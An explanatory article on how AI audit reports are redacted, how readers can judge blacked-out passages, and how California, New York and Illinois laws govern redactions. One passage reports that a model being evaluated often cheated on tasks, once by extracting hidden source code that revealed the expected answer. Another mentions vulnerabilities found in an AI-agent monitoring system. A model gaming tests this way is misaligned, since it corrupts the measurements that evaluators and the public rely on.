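# Redaction of AI Audit Findings and How Readers Can Trust Redacted Reports

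## What is removed from AI audit reports and why

Redaction is the removal of specific content from the public version of a document that exists in full elsewhere. In AI auditing, that document is usually an audit report, in which an outside auditor assesses an AI system or its developer, the company behind it (such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI). Auditors work largely from material the developer controls, such as unreleased models, training records and interviews with staff. Some of it is commercially secret, some would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and much of it is also the evidence for their findings. The public version therefore tends to have gaps, and readers who cannot see the unredacted version have to work out how far to trust the rest.

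Editorial control over AI audit reports became an open dispute in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

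### The documents

Outside firms write compliance audits, which test whether a developer followed a law or its own published rules. The developer's managers and board normally read them first, and regulators or the public see them only if a law or a promise requires it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic commits to commissioning such a review about once a year. The review covers procedure, not whether the company's safety judgments were right, and Anthropic does not promise in that clause to publish the result.

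Testing organisations write reports on particular AI models for the developer and for researchers, officials and journalists who want a judgment from someone other than the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published one in June 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post that, in return, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish.

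Developers also write risk reports about their own models for their staff, governing bodies and the public. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, and at least 200 of its employees are to receive the final unredacted version. These reports raise the same problem as audit reports when an outsider reads the unredacted version and publicly vouches for it. The fullest example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful autonomous action that contributes to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked for a public opinion on the argument and the redactions.

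For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could publish, and METR wrote a single public report that no company had the right to veto.

### Trade secrets, security weaknesses and hazardous details

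Trade secrets are facts whose commercial value depends on rivals not having them. By METR's account, the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 report were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Such details are awkward to cut because they can also matter for safety. For example, METR needed to know whether Opus 4 might be dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Growth in effective compute, an estimate of how much computation it would take to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, is a useful clue. A competitor could use that figure to gauge Anthropic's progress, but a safety researcher could also use it to judge how far the new model might have advanced beyond the old tests.

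A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what they consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Wider access will probably increase this overlap. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements OpenAI reached with four evaluators in late 2026, under which assessors may receive source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages).

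Security weaknesses are flaws that an attacker or a misbehaving AI system could exploit. In the summer of 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents, and they found several vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report. The nonprofits agreed to give the public only a broad summary, and OpenAI could also redact sensitive information. The case for withholding details is strong until a flaw is fixed, because a precise description would show others how to exploit it, and weaker afterward. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, so the public cannot tell whether the original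 reason for secrecy still holds.

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack produce hazardous capability details. A biology test may include questions about difficult laboratory steps, reference answers, and transcripts of the model's replies. A cyber test may produce a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The public version can usually include the score while the test material is withheld. Anthropic's policy allows redaction to prevent harm to the public. For the most worrying chemical and biological threats, Anthropic plans to identify specific pathways and share that work with policymakers. Even details that look harmless alone need some care, since a reader may be able to combine them.

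These reasons do not deserve equal deference. Withholding a laboratory protocol protects everyone, including the reader, while withholding a training method mainly protects the developer and makes claims somewhat harder for the reader to check. A reader who sees a redaction labeled only "sensitive" cannot tell which reason applies. In 2025, Anthropic separated the two, citing misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that the redacted information fell into those categories.

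Some other material is removed for legal or privacy reasons. Export controls, national security restrictions or a contract with a third party may forbid disclosure, or a passage may identify private individuals.

### Redaction, omission, summary and paraphrase

A gap in a public report may be an omission rather than a redaction, meaning the writer never included the material, so there is no fuller version to check. METR says in the Frontier Risk Report that it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim about a company because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Removing every redaction would not necessarily reveal such a claim, because METR may never have written it down.

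In a summary, the writer replaces a long text with a short one and chooses which points matter. The public account of the OpenAI monitoring review is a summary. So is the outline of planned security controls on Anthropic's (2026) policy updates page, which the company kept general to avoid compromising its defences. A paraphrase stays closer to the original, replacing a specific statement with a vaguer one at the same point in the text. Anthropic did something close to this after METR recommended that it summarise what it had redacted about capability differences between models. In the final version, readers learn that METR received an estimate of the growth in effective compute, but they don't see the estimate.

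Redactions can be marked in the text or made silently. Anthropic marked each redaction in the 2025 report where it occurred, and METR confirmed this. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a company's redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting detail had been removed without a note. Lucas Sato of METR later gave readers a list of what had been removed from its earlier report on GPT-5, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of these cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers who trust METR may find this reassuring, but they could not have compiled the list from the report alone.

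### Premises and illustrations

In an audit report, the auditor argues from evidence to a conclusion, so the damage from removing a passage depends on its role in that argument. The GPT-5.6 Sol report illustrates this because METR published both the evidence and the conclusion. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them. METR declined to treat any of these as a robust measurement.

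If OpenAI had asked METR to cut the anecdote about the source code, readers would have lost an illustration. Cutting the few lines on how METR counted cheating would have been more misleading, because the 11.3-hour figure would then have looked like a finding.

Removed content is material if it could change a careful reader's view of the report's conclusion. Anthropic's policy uses a stricter test for when a risk report is "significantly redacted". The missing information must be important enough, in the eyes of a reasonable outside safety researcher, that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree". A missing premise might shift a reader's confidence a good deal without meeting Anthropic's test.

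Redactions of material information can also be justified. METR identified only two redactions in the 2025 report as material to its assessment, and it thought both were appropriate. They covered the effective compute estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR based its agreement about Opus 4 on evidence and reasoning in the report, which an outsider can largely retrace. But its agreement that the same conclusion covers Opus 4.1 depended on redacted information, so the public has to rely on METR's word for that part.

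A contract that protects only an auditor's conclusions gives readers limited assurance, because a conclusion can be true even when the evidence offered for it is inadequate. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to five passages missing from the public version (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low, relying partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. Under OpenAI's pilot with the evaluator Apollo Research, according to The Geek's Russian-language account, *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI may require Apollo to withhold confidential data and part of the evidence, but not a conclusion because it is unfavourable. Apollo could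 therefore publish an unfavourable conclusion without the evidence needed to persuade readers of it.

### One finding in four versions

Anyone reading a redacted report needs answers to three questions. What did the developer or auditor remove? Is the reason good? Does the conclusion survive? An invented finding about a model's safeguards, six sentences long, shows how much the manner of removal affects the answers. Here it is in full:

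> We tested whether the filter on the developer's model stops users from getting instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Our testers made 400 attempts, of which 12 succeeded. All 12 used the file-upload feature, which the filter does not scan, and every attempt through that feature succeeded. The developer had not closed this gap when our testing ended. It offers file upload only to 30 vetted business customers, and its staff review their use every day. We conclude that the safeguards are adequate for the current release.

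A reader of this version can follow the reasoning and dispute it. The overall success rate of 3 per cent means very little, because the filter stopped all 388 attempts by other routes but none of the 12 by file upload. The conclusion depends on the feature being restricted to 30 customers, so a sceptic would ask how the developer vetted them and whether it plans to offer the feature more widely.

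Now the auditor hides the open flaw, with marks:

> We tested whether the filter on the developer's model stops users from getting instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Of our testers' 400 attempts, 12 succeeded. Those 12 were the only attempts made through [REDACTED: feature A, open security flaw], which the filter does not scan. The developer had not closed this gap when our testing ended. It offers [REDACTED: feature A] only to 30 vetted business customers, and its staff review their use every day. We conclude that the safeguards are adequate for the current release.

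The reader can still judge almost everything. They know that the name of one feature is missing, can see that an unfixed flaw is a good reason to withhold it, and can follow the argument to its conclusion. Without the repeated label "feature A", nobody could tell that the restricted feature is also the leaky one. If the developer had also blacked out the sentence about the 30 customers as commercially sensitive, the reader would see an unfixed flaw and a favourable conclusion that did not follow from it, but would at least know that something between them had been removed.

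With a silent redaction that knowledge goes too:

> We tested whether the filter on the developer's model stops users from getting instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Our testers made 400 attempts, and 12 succeeded. We conclude that the safeguards are adequate for the current release.

Every remaining sentence is true, but a reader would naturally conclude that the filter fails about 3 per cent of the time whatever the user tries, and go on to debate whether 3 per cent is tolerable. An alert reader might wonder what the 12 successes had in common, but would have no reason to ask what is missing, because a terse auditor with nothing to hide could have written the same three sentences.

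Finally, a paraphrase:

> We tested the model's safeguards against biological misuse. A small proportion of attempts to bypass them succeeded. The successful attempts had a common cause, which the developer is addressing. Access controls limit the resulting risk. We conclude that the safeguards are adequate for the current release.

The public paraphrase keeps the outline of the argument, with a flaw, a control that contains it, and a conclusion. It omits the quantities and the fact that every attempt by one route worked. It also replaces "had not closed" with "is addressing", which is more favorable to the developer. The auditor could have written that all 12 successes came through one feature, that every attempt through it worked, that the gap remained open, and that only 30 vetted customers had access. This would have withheld only the feature's name. A reader who has only the public text,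 however, cannot see what was changed or tell whether the auditor paraphrased carefully.

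## What readers infer from a blacked-out passage

A blacked-out passage in an audit report is itself evidence, because someone chose to black it out. How much it should lower a reader's confidence depends on why people withhold information. Economists have studied that question since the early 1980s in research on voluntary disclosure, usually using the case of a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. A developer is in roughly the same position towards readers of a report on its models, although the comparison fails in places.

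### When silence means the worst

Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may print the exact number on the box, print something vague, or leave it blank, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty.

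The argument works for any quality that buyers can rank. Suppose a product comes in seven grades, with seven the best, and the seller says only that this one is a three, a six or a seven. A seller with a seven would have said so, and once buyers have ruled out seven, a seller with a six would have said so too, which leaves three. Buyers read every vague statement as the worst thing it could mean, and sellers who expect this disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling, because it starts with the best sellers, who disclose their grade to avoid being taken for average, and continues down the scale until only the worst have nothing to gain by disclosing.

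Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game. A salesman may report or conceal each piece of data he holds about his product, but may not misreport any. Milgrom's other example, a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator, is closer to AI auditing. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever the firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm's best reply is to withhold nothing.

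If these conditions held for AI audit reports, readers should assume the worst about every redacted passage, and the reports would contain hardly any redactions. They contain many, so at least one of the conditions must fail.

### Costs and doubt

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In his model, a manager releases information only when it is good enough to be worth the cost of disclosing it. The higher that cost, the better the information must be before the manager releases it (summarised in Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

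Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, buyers pay a dollar for each apple they expect, and an honest label costs the seller $10. If every seller with fewer than 20 apples leaves the box blank, blank boxes hold 10 apples on average and sell for $10. A seller with 20 apples would also keep $10 after paying for a label, so that seller does equally well with or without one. Sellers with more than 20 apples label their boxes, and sellers with fewer don't. Buyers still expect fewer apples in a blank box than in the average box, which holds 50, but they would assume it was empty only if labels were free. If a label costs $50, nobody uses one, and buyers learn nothing from a blank box.

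Disclosure can hurt a developer by revealing a training method to a rival or an unfixed flaw to an attacker. Christina Zhu notes in lecture slides on Verrecchia's model that the commercial cost of disclosure may decrease over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure. A black box over a security flaw is therefore weak evidence of bad news on the day the report comes out, but stronger evidence if it is still there a year after the developer says it has fixed the flaw. Richarson reports a later result of Verrecchia's that the threshold is also lower when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more. So a reader should probably be more suspicious of a missing test score than of a missing rough estimate.

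In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, disclosure is still free, but buyers don't know whether the seller has anything to disclose. Suppose half of the apple sellers never counted their apples and so cannot label the box. Blank boxes now come both from these sellers, whose boxes hold 50 apples on average, and from sellers who counted and withheld a low number. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so a blank box sells for about $41. A seller who knows that the box holds 30 apples leaves it blank and gets the $41. If only one seller in ten has failed to count, the price of a blank box drops to about $24, and fewer of the sellers who counted gain by withholding the number.

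### Which assumptions hold for AI audits

The assumption that disclosure is harmless fails most plainly, because revealing trade secrets, security flaws or hazardous details does harm. When the passage is a laboratory protocol, the harm falls mainly on the public, so a responsible developer would withhold it whether or not the test result was flattering. Readers can therefore infer very little from a blacked-out protocol about how the model did on the test.

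Readers can detect withholding, as Milgrom's condition requires, only when the developer marks it. If the cuts are silent, the reader is like Dye's buyer, who cannot tell a seller who is hiding information from one who never had it. Even a marked redaction leaves some doubt, because the reader knows that text was removed but not whether it bears on the conclusion.

Grossman also assumed that buyers could check the seller's statements afterwards at no cost. Someone who buys a diamond can weigh it and return it if it is too light. He contrasted this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague for any patient to verify. "The safeguards are adequate" is closer to the doctor's claim. The reasons given for redactions are no easier to check, since a reader needs the unredacted version to know whether a passage labelled as a trade secret contains one.

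Apple buyers all want more apples, but readers of an audit report want different things, so "the worst" depends on who is reading. In 2025, for example, Anthropic withheld an estimate of effective compute growth. A high figure might please an investor and worry a safety researcher, and Anthropic could have had reason to hide either a high or a low figure from its competitors. Readers cannot tell whether the hidden figure is high or low just from knowing that a developer acts in its own interest.

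Finally, in these models, buyers pay less when they distrust a seller who withholds information. Most readers of an audit report aren't buying anything, and a researcher's private doubts will not trouble a developer much unless customers, insurers or officials share them and act. Milgrom's regulator could refuse a licence. Without someone who can impose a consequence like that, developers would have little reason to disclose more, however sceptical readers were.

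### How much suspicion a black box deserves

If extreme scepticism is too strong, a reader needs some way to arrive at a moderate amount. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives one. Call a passage damaging if reading it would lower a careful reader's confidence in the report's conclusion, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10 per cent of the sensitive passages in a developer's reports are damaging. The developer redacts 90 per cent of the damaging passages and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. The probability that a given black box hides something damaging is then

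(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25 per cent.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are damaging, and the developer redacts 90 of them along with 270 of the 900 harmless ones. Readers then see 360 redacted passages, of which 90, or one in four, are damaging. A redaction therefore raises the probability that a passage is damaging from 10 to 25 per cent, which is enough to justify a question but far from enough to presume guilt.

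The result depends heavily on how often the developer redacts harmless material. In the table, the developer redacts 90 per cent of the damaging passages in every case, and only the share of harmless passages it redacts changes.

| Share of harmless passages redacted | Black boxes per 1,000 passages | Damaging passages hidden | Probability that a box hides something damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 90 | 91% |
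| 5% | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| 30% | 360 | 90 | 25% |
| 60% | 630 | 90 | 14% |
| 90% | 900 | 90 | 10% |

If a developer rarely redacts harmless passages, readers have good reason to suspect each box. If it redacts 90 per cent of everything, a box doesn't change the original 10 per cent chance that the passage is damaging. Both developers have hidden the same 90 damaging passages, so a developer with something to hide has a reason to redact generously. Each additional harmless redaction makes the damaging ones look more ordinary. A reader should therefore look at the whole report as well as at each box. In a report with 20 sensitive passages, the developer would hide 1.8 damaging ones on average in every row of the table, however innocent each box seemed.

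The same calculation can also favour the developer. Suppose the auditor can refuse cuts to damaging passages and uses that right well, so that only 10 per cent of them are blacked out, while 30 per cent of harmless passages still are. A black box then lowers the probability that the passage is damaging to about 4 per cent. Whether a black box should reassure or alarm readers therefore depends on the redaction rules, which the page alone does not show.

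In practice, readers don't know any of these numbers. They might estimate the prior from a developer's record in earlier audits, if there were enough of them, but only someone who has read the redacted text can know the two redaction rates. Two sensible people could easily read the same report and arrive at estimates of 10 and 60 per cent, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

### How people react in experiments

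Readers don't work through Bayes' rule when they see a blacked-out passage, and the experimental evidence on how they do interpret it is mixed.

Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016), in *Classified or Coverup?*, tested how redactions affect belief in a conspiracy theory about TWA Flight 800, which exploded after leaving New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed an explosion in the fuel tank, while conspiracy theorists blame a US Navy missile. In 2014 the researchers recruited 2,524 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them all a balanced paragraph about the crash. One group then read three government documents supporting the official account. Another read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so both groups saw the same words. A control group read old recipes.

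Everyone then rated five statements about the crash on a six-point scale, scored so that higher numbers meant stronger belief in a conspiracy. The average was 2.60 for the recipe readers, 2.32 for those with clean documents and 2.52 for those with black boxes. The boxes raised the average by 0.15 standard deviations compared with clean documents, which is a small effect. The effect looks larger in the share of people whose average fell on the conspiracy side of the scale, which was 18 per cent with clean documents, 24 per cent with black boxes and 26 per cent among the recipe readers. The boxes therefore cancelled most of the reduction in belief that the clean documents had produced.

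The first experiment gave no reason for the redactions, which might have made people more suspicious. So in 2015 the researchers repeated it with 2,515 new participants and told those in the redaction group that the government had cut details to protect aviation safety and national security. The boxes still raised the average, from 2.35 to 2.50, but this time the redacted documents averaged less than the recipes did (2.64). This doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people within a single experiment to get a reason or not, and the effect of the boxes was similar in both years.

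Nyhan and colleagues had also expected people prone to conspiracy theories to react more strongly to the boxes, but they found no such difference in either experiment, and ordinary readers became more suspicious too. Inattention does not explain the result, since people in the first experiment spent almost as long on the redacted documents (285 seconds) as on the unredacted ones (287).

In a post about the research, Nyhan (2016) applied it to the "28 pages" that the US government withheld from a document about the September 11 attacks. Withholding them fuelled claims that the government was hiding evidence of Saudi complicity, and he called such withholding "so often counterproductive". The experiments support the narrower claim that redacted documents persuade people less than complete ones. In neither study did redacted documents leave people more inclined to believe in a conspiracy than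 reading no documents at all, so the results give a developer little reason to publish nothing instead of a redacted report.

The experiments also don't show that readers were unreasonable. Participants had no way of knowing that the boxes hid nothing, and in the worked example a careful reader would also have become more suspicious. The researchers measured whether people react to redactions, but had no standard for how strongly they should react. They left the number and position of the boxes, and the quality of the reasons, for later work. They expected real redactions, which remove text, to have larger effects.

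*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) uses a simple game to test whether unravelling happens. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, unravelling leads sellers to disclose everything. In the game, a sender with private information decides whether to share it, and a receiver must act on whatever arrives, including silence. Unravelling was incomplete, because senders shared good news but withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, and their actions matched their stated beliefs, so the mistake was in their beliefs. Senders, on average, correctly judged how receivers would act, and the more they expected silence to work, the more they withheld.

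Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when people did not get repeated feedback. This is a serious qualification to the laboratory result, but it hardly matters for audit reports, because people who read a redacted report almost never see the unredacted version and find out whether they guessed right. Investors who read redacted securities filings may at least see how the company fares afterwards.

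Neither experiment used an AI report, and people who read audit reports closely are probably more expert than Mechanical Turk workers. If both findings do apply to audit reports, readers would be suspicious of black boxes even when nothing is under them, and not suspicious enough when information is left out without a mark. A developer that wanted to avoid suspicion would then have a reason to cut passages without marking the cuts, or to persuade the auditor to leave them out of the draft.

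### What a reader needs from outside

Readers cannot work out the two redaction rates from the public text, however carefully they read it, so they need information from someone who has seen more. That could be an external reviewer, an outside party who reads the unredacted version and comments on it in public. In the worked example, the probability that the passage contained something damaging was 25 per cent. If a reviewer would spot and report a damaging passage 80 per cent of the time, and never objects to harmless ones, the reviewer's silence after reading the passage lowers that probability to about 6 per cent.

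The reviewer's freedom to object matters as much as having read the unredacted text. If the developer can veto what the reviewer publishes, and objections to damaging cuts get through only 20 per cent of the time, the reviewer's silence lowers the probability that a cut hides something damaging only to 21 per cent. METR's review of the 2025 Anthropic report was quite informative because Anthropic had asked for METR's public opinion on the redactions themselves. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the absence of an objection there is less reassuring.

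If a developer later restores some of the passages it blacked out, readers can count how many were damaging and use that rate instead of a guess, provided that the developer did not restore only the harmless ones. A written rule for what the developer may remove would also help, if someone checked that the developer followed it.

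## Who decides what is removed

How much a redaction should worry a reader depends largely on who made it. The developer, the auditor or a regulator can decide what to remove, and each knows different things and has different things to lose. In the United States, both state laws and the contracts that evaluators sign mostly leave the final decision to the developer.

### Three routes from draft to publication

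In the invented pathogen filter report discussed earlier, only 30 vetted customers could use the leaky feature. The auditor has just finished the full draft.

If the developer redacts the report, the auditor hands it over and has no further role. Security staff might mark the name of the feature and lawyers anything that could be a trade secret, and the company publishes the rest. Nobody is better placed than the developer to judge the harm from disclosure, since it knows whether its engineers have closed the gap and whether rivals already use the same filter. It also has the strongest motive to cut too much, because an embarrassing sentence would hurt it considerably if published, and the harm from removing the sentence falls mostly on readers. The number of customers is a hard case, because a company could sincerely consider it commercially sensitive, but the report's conclusion depends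 on it.

If the auditor redacts, the developer reads the draft and lists the passages it considers sensitive, and the auditor decides which to cut. The auditor knows which sentences support the conclusion, so it can keep the limit on customers, perhaps by changing "30" to "a small number". It is less able to tell whether a description would help a competitor or an attacker, and often has to take the developer's word. Its incentives are mixed, because its reports are useful only if readers trust them, but the developer controls its access and may also pay it. Publishing a secret by mistake could lead to a lawsuit under a non-disclosure agreement, while an unnecessary cut leads to a complaint at worst, so an auditor in doubt will probably cut. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which no company could veto, came close to this arrangement.

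If a regulator decides, the developer sends an agency the complete report with its proposed redactions and a reason for each, and an official accepts or rejects them before the report is published. The official has no product to protect and sees reports from several companies, so they may notice when one company claims something is secret that another publishes. But few agencies have many staff who can judge whether a sentence about a training method would be valuable to a competitor. Officials also have a reason to allow too many redactions, since the press is more likely to blame them for a disclosure that helped an attacker than for a report with too many gaps. Holding the complete reports also makes the agency a target for theft.

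A regulator can also hold the complete report without approving each cut, as in EU audits of large online platforms. It can then catch an abusive redaction after publication. No US state law requires an agency to approve redactions in advance, so the important difference among these laws is whether officials can ever see what the developer removed.

### California's clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) became the model for the other states. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 does not require an audit, but frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part.

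When a developer publishes these documents, it may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

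"Necessary" is a strict test, and a passage that is merely embarrassing does not meet it. But the developer applies the test to its own documents and does not have to send anyone the original, so an official who suspects an unnecessary cut would need a whistleblower or a lawsuit to find out what was removed. The developer must also describe each redaction, which helps readers a little. In the filter report, "the name of a feature with an open security flaw" would give both the character of the missing text and the justification for removing it. "Trade secret" alone would give a justification but reveal almost nothing about the content. The California Legislature defined neither "character" nor "justification", so a developer can argue that those two words are enough.

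The clause covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53. The law doesn't require anyone to explain redactions in an evaluation that METR posts on its own website, or in an audit that a developer voluntarily commissions and publishes. The duty to describe redactions also has little effect on risk assessments, because developers need only publish summaries of them and can leave out an awkward result without redacting anything. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

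Some of the secrets in a developer's documents belong to other companies, such as suppliers of training data. Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that SB 53 mentions only the developer's own trade secrets. A developer might argue that it must redact a supplier's secrets to comply with other laws, but it is unclear how much redaction that argument would justify. The developer may breach its agreement with the supplier if it redacts too little, and it risks a penalty from the state if it redacts too much. Martinez also reads the clause as giving developers no right to redact what they send only to the government, such as their quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. This limit has less effect than it otherwise would because the developer writes those summaries and chooses what goes into them.

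California's AB 1405, which deals with the registration of AI auditors, became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California State Assembly staff, analysing an earlier version, described a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires. If that definition survived, it excludes audits that developers commission voluntarily, and SB 53 does not require any audits. A machine-generated summary of the March 2026 text, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, lists a ban on auditors disclosing information without authorisation. Such a ban would tend to strengthen the developer's position, because auditors would normally need the developer's authorisation.

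### New York's two versions

New York legislators first gave state officials a much fuller view than California did, then withdrew it. They passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that a New York governor can sign a bill in return for a promise that the legislature will pass a second bill changing it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms on 19 December 2025.

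Under the text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer had to publish its safety and security protocol with "appropriate redactions". The definition allowed cuts necessary for any of five purposes:

- protecting public safety, as far as the developer could reasonably predict the risk
- protecting trade secrets
- keeping back confidential information where state or federal law required it
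- protecting the privacy of employees or customers
- keeping back information that state or federal law otherwise controlled

The developer would have sent the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. If they asked, it would also have had to show them the protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". An official could have compared the two versions and checked whether each redaction served one of the five purposes. If one did not, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction or a declaration, as well as a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban on knowingly misleading statements also covered misleading omissions. The public would have received less information, because developers did not have to explain their redactions.

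Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the earlier text and adopted California's redaction clause almost word for word. Readers gained a description of each redaction's character and justification, but the rules on transparency and reporting no longer give officials a right to a nearly complete copy. The replacement lets the attorney general sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, but does not provide for an injunction. The ban on misleading statements no longer mentions omissions, and the definition of a trade secret is gone.

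In New York, developers must now give the public an explanation that the state can no longer check. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write regulations. MultiState notes that the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it might be able to ask for fuller copies.

Summaries of these laws are unreliable on audit and redaction requirements. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit, with a redacted public report, among the law's requirements. The signed text does not include this requirement, and MultiState explains that legislators had removed it in an earlier amendment. But MultiState describes the attorney general's copy under the original bill as "unredacted", although federal law could still have required some redactions.

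### Illinois, step by step

DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

A developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the section of the Act that covers safety frameworks, model reports and audits. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

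The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. In return, it may impose security protocols, such as restricting note-taking and copying, requiring the auditor to read the material on its premises, and demanding confidentiality. These rules are sensible for people handling valuable secrets, but an auditor who had to leave the notes behind will struggle to show that a redaction distorts a finding, and the confidentiality terms may prevent any public objection.

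In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also cover the audit's methods, the nature of the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

The Illinois Act requires the developer to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving the report. New York's first version used the same phrase and defined it, but the Illinois Act does not. A separate clause limits redactions by repeating California's grounds and its duty to describe each redaction. That clause covers trade secrets but not the broader category of confidential business information, which the Act mentions only as a reason for security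 protocols. An auditor may therefore read some material in confidence that the developer cannot redact from the public copy unless another ground applies.

The auditor has no say in the redactions. The lead auditor certifies the full report, and the Act does not require anyone to check whether the redacted version fairly represents it. An auditor can prepare for redactions by stating each conclusion next to its reasons and keeping secret details in separate sentences, so that the developer can remove the details without removing the argument.

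The developer sends the redacted report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general. On request, it must also give them access to the report, again "with redactions" on the same grounds as the public copy. No provision requires the developer to give either office the full report. Another part of the Act exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report held by either office from public records requests, which would matter if a developer volunteered a complete copy or the attorney general obtained one in a lawsuit.

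Officials can argue that they should see more than the public does. Redactions must be necessary, and removing a trade secret may be unnecessary in a copy that officials can lawfully keep confidential. Still, the developer would make the first decision, and the Act's list of failures that lead to a penalty does not include refusing access. The list does include failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, which could cover an over-redacted report. The maximum penalty is $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. Only the attorney general can sue, and might have to do so without having seen the missing text.

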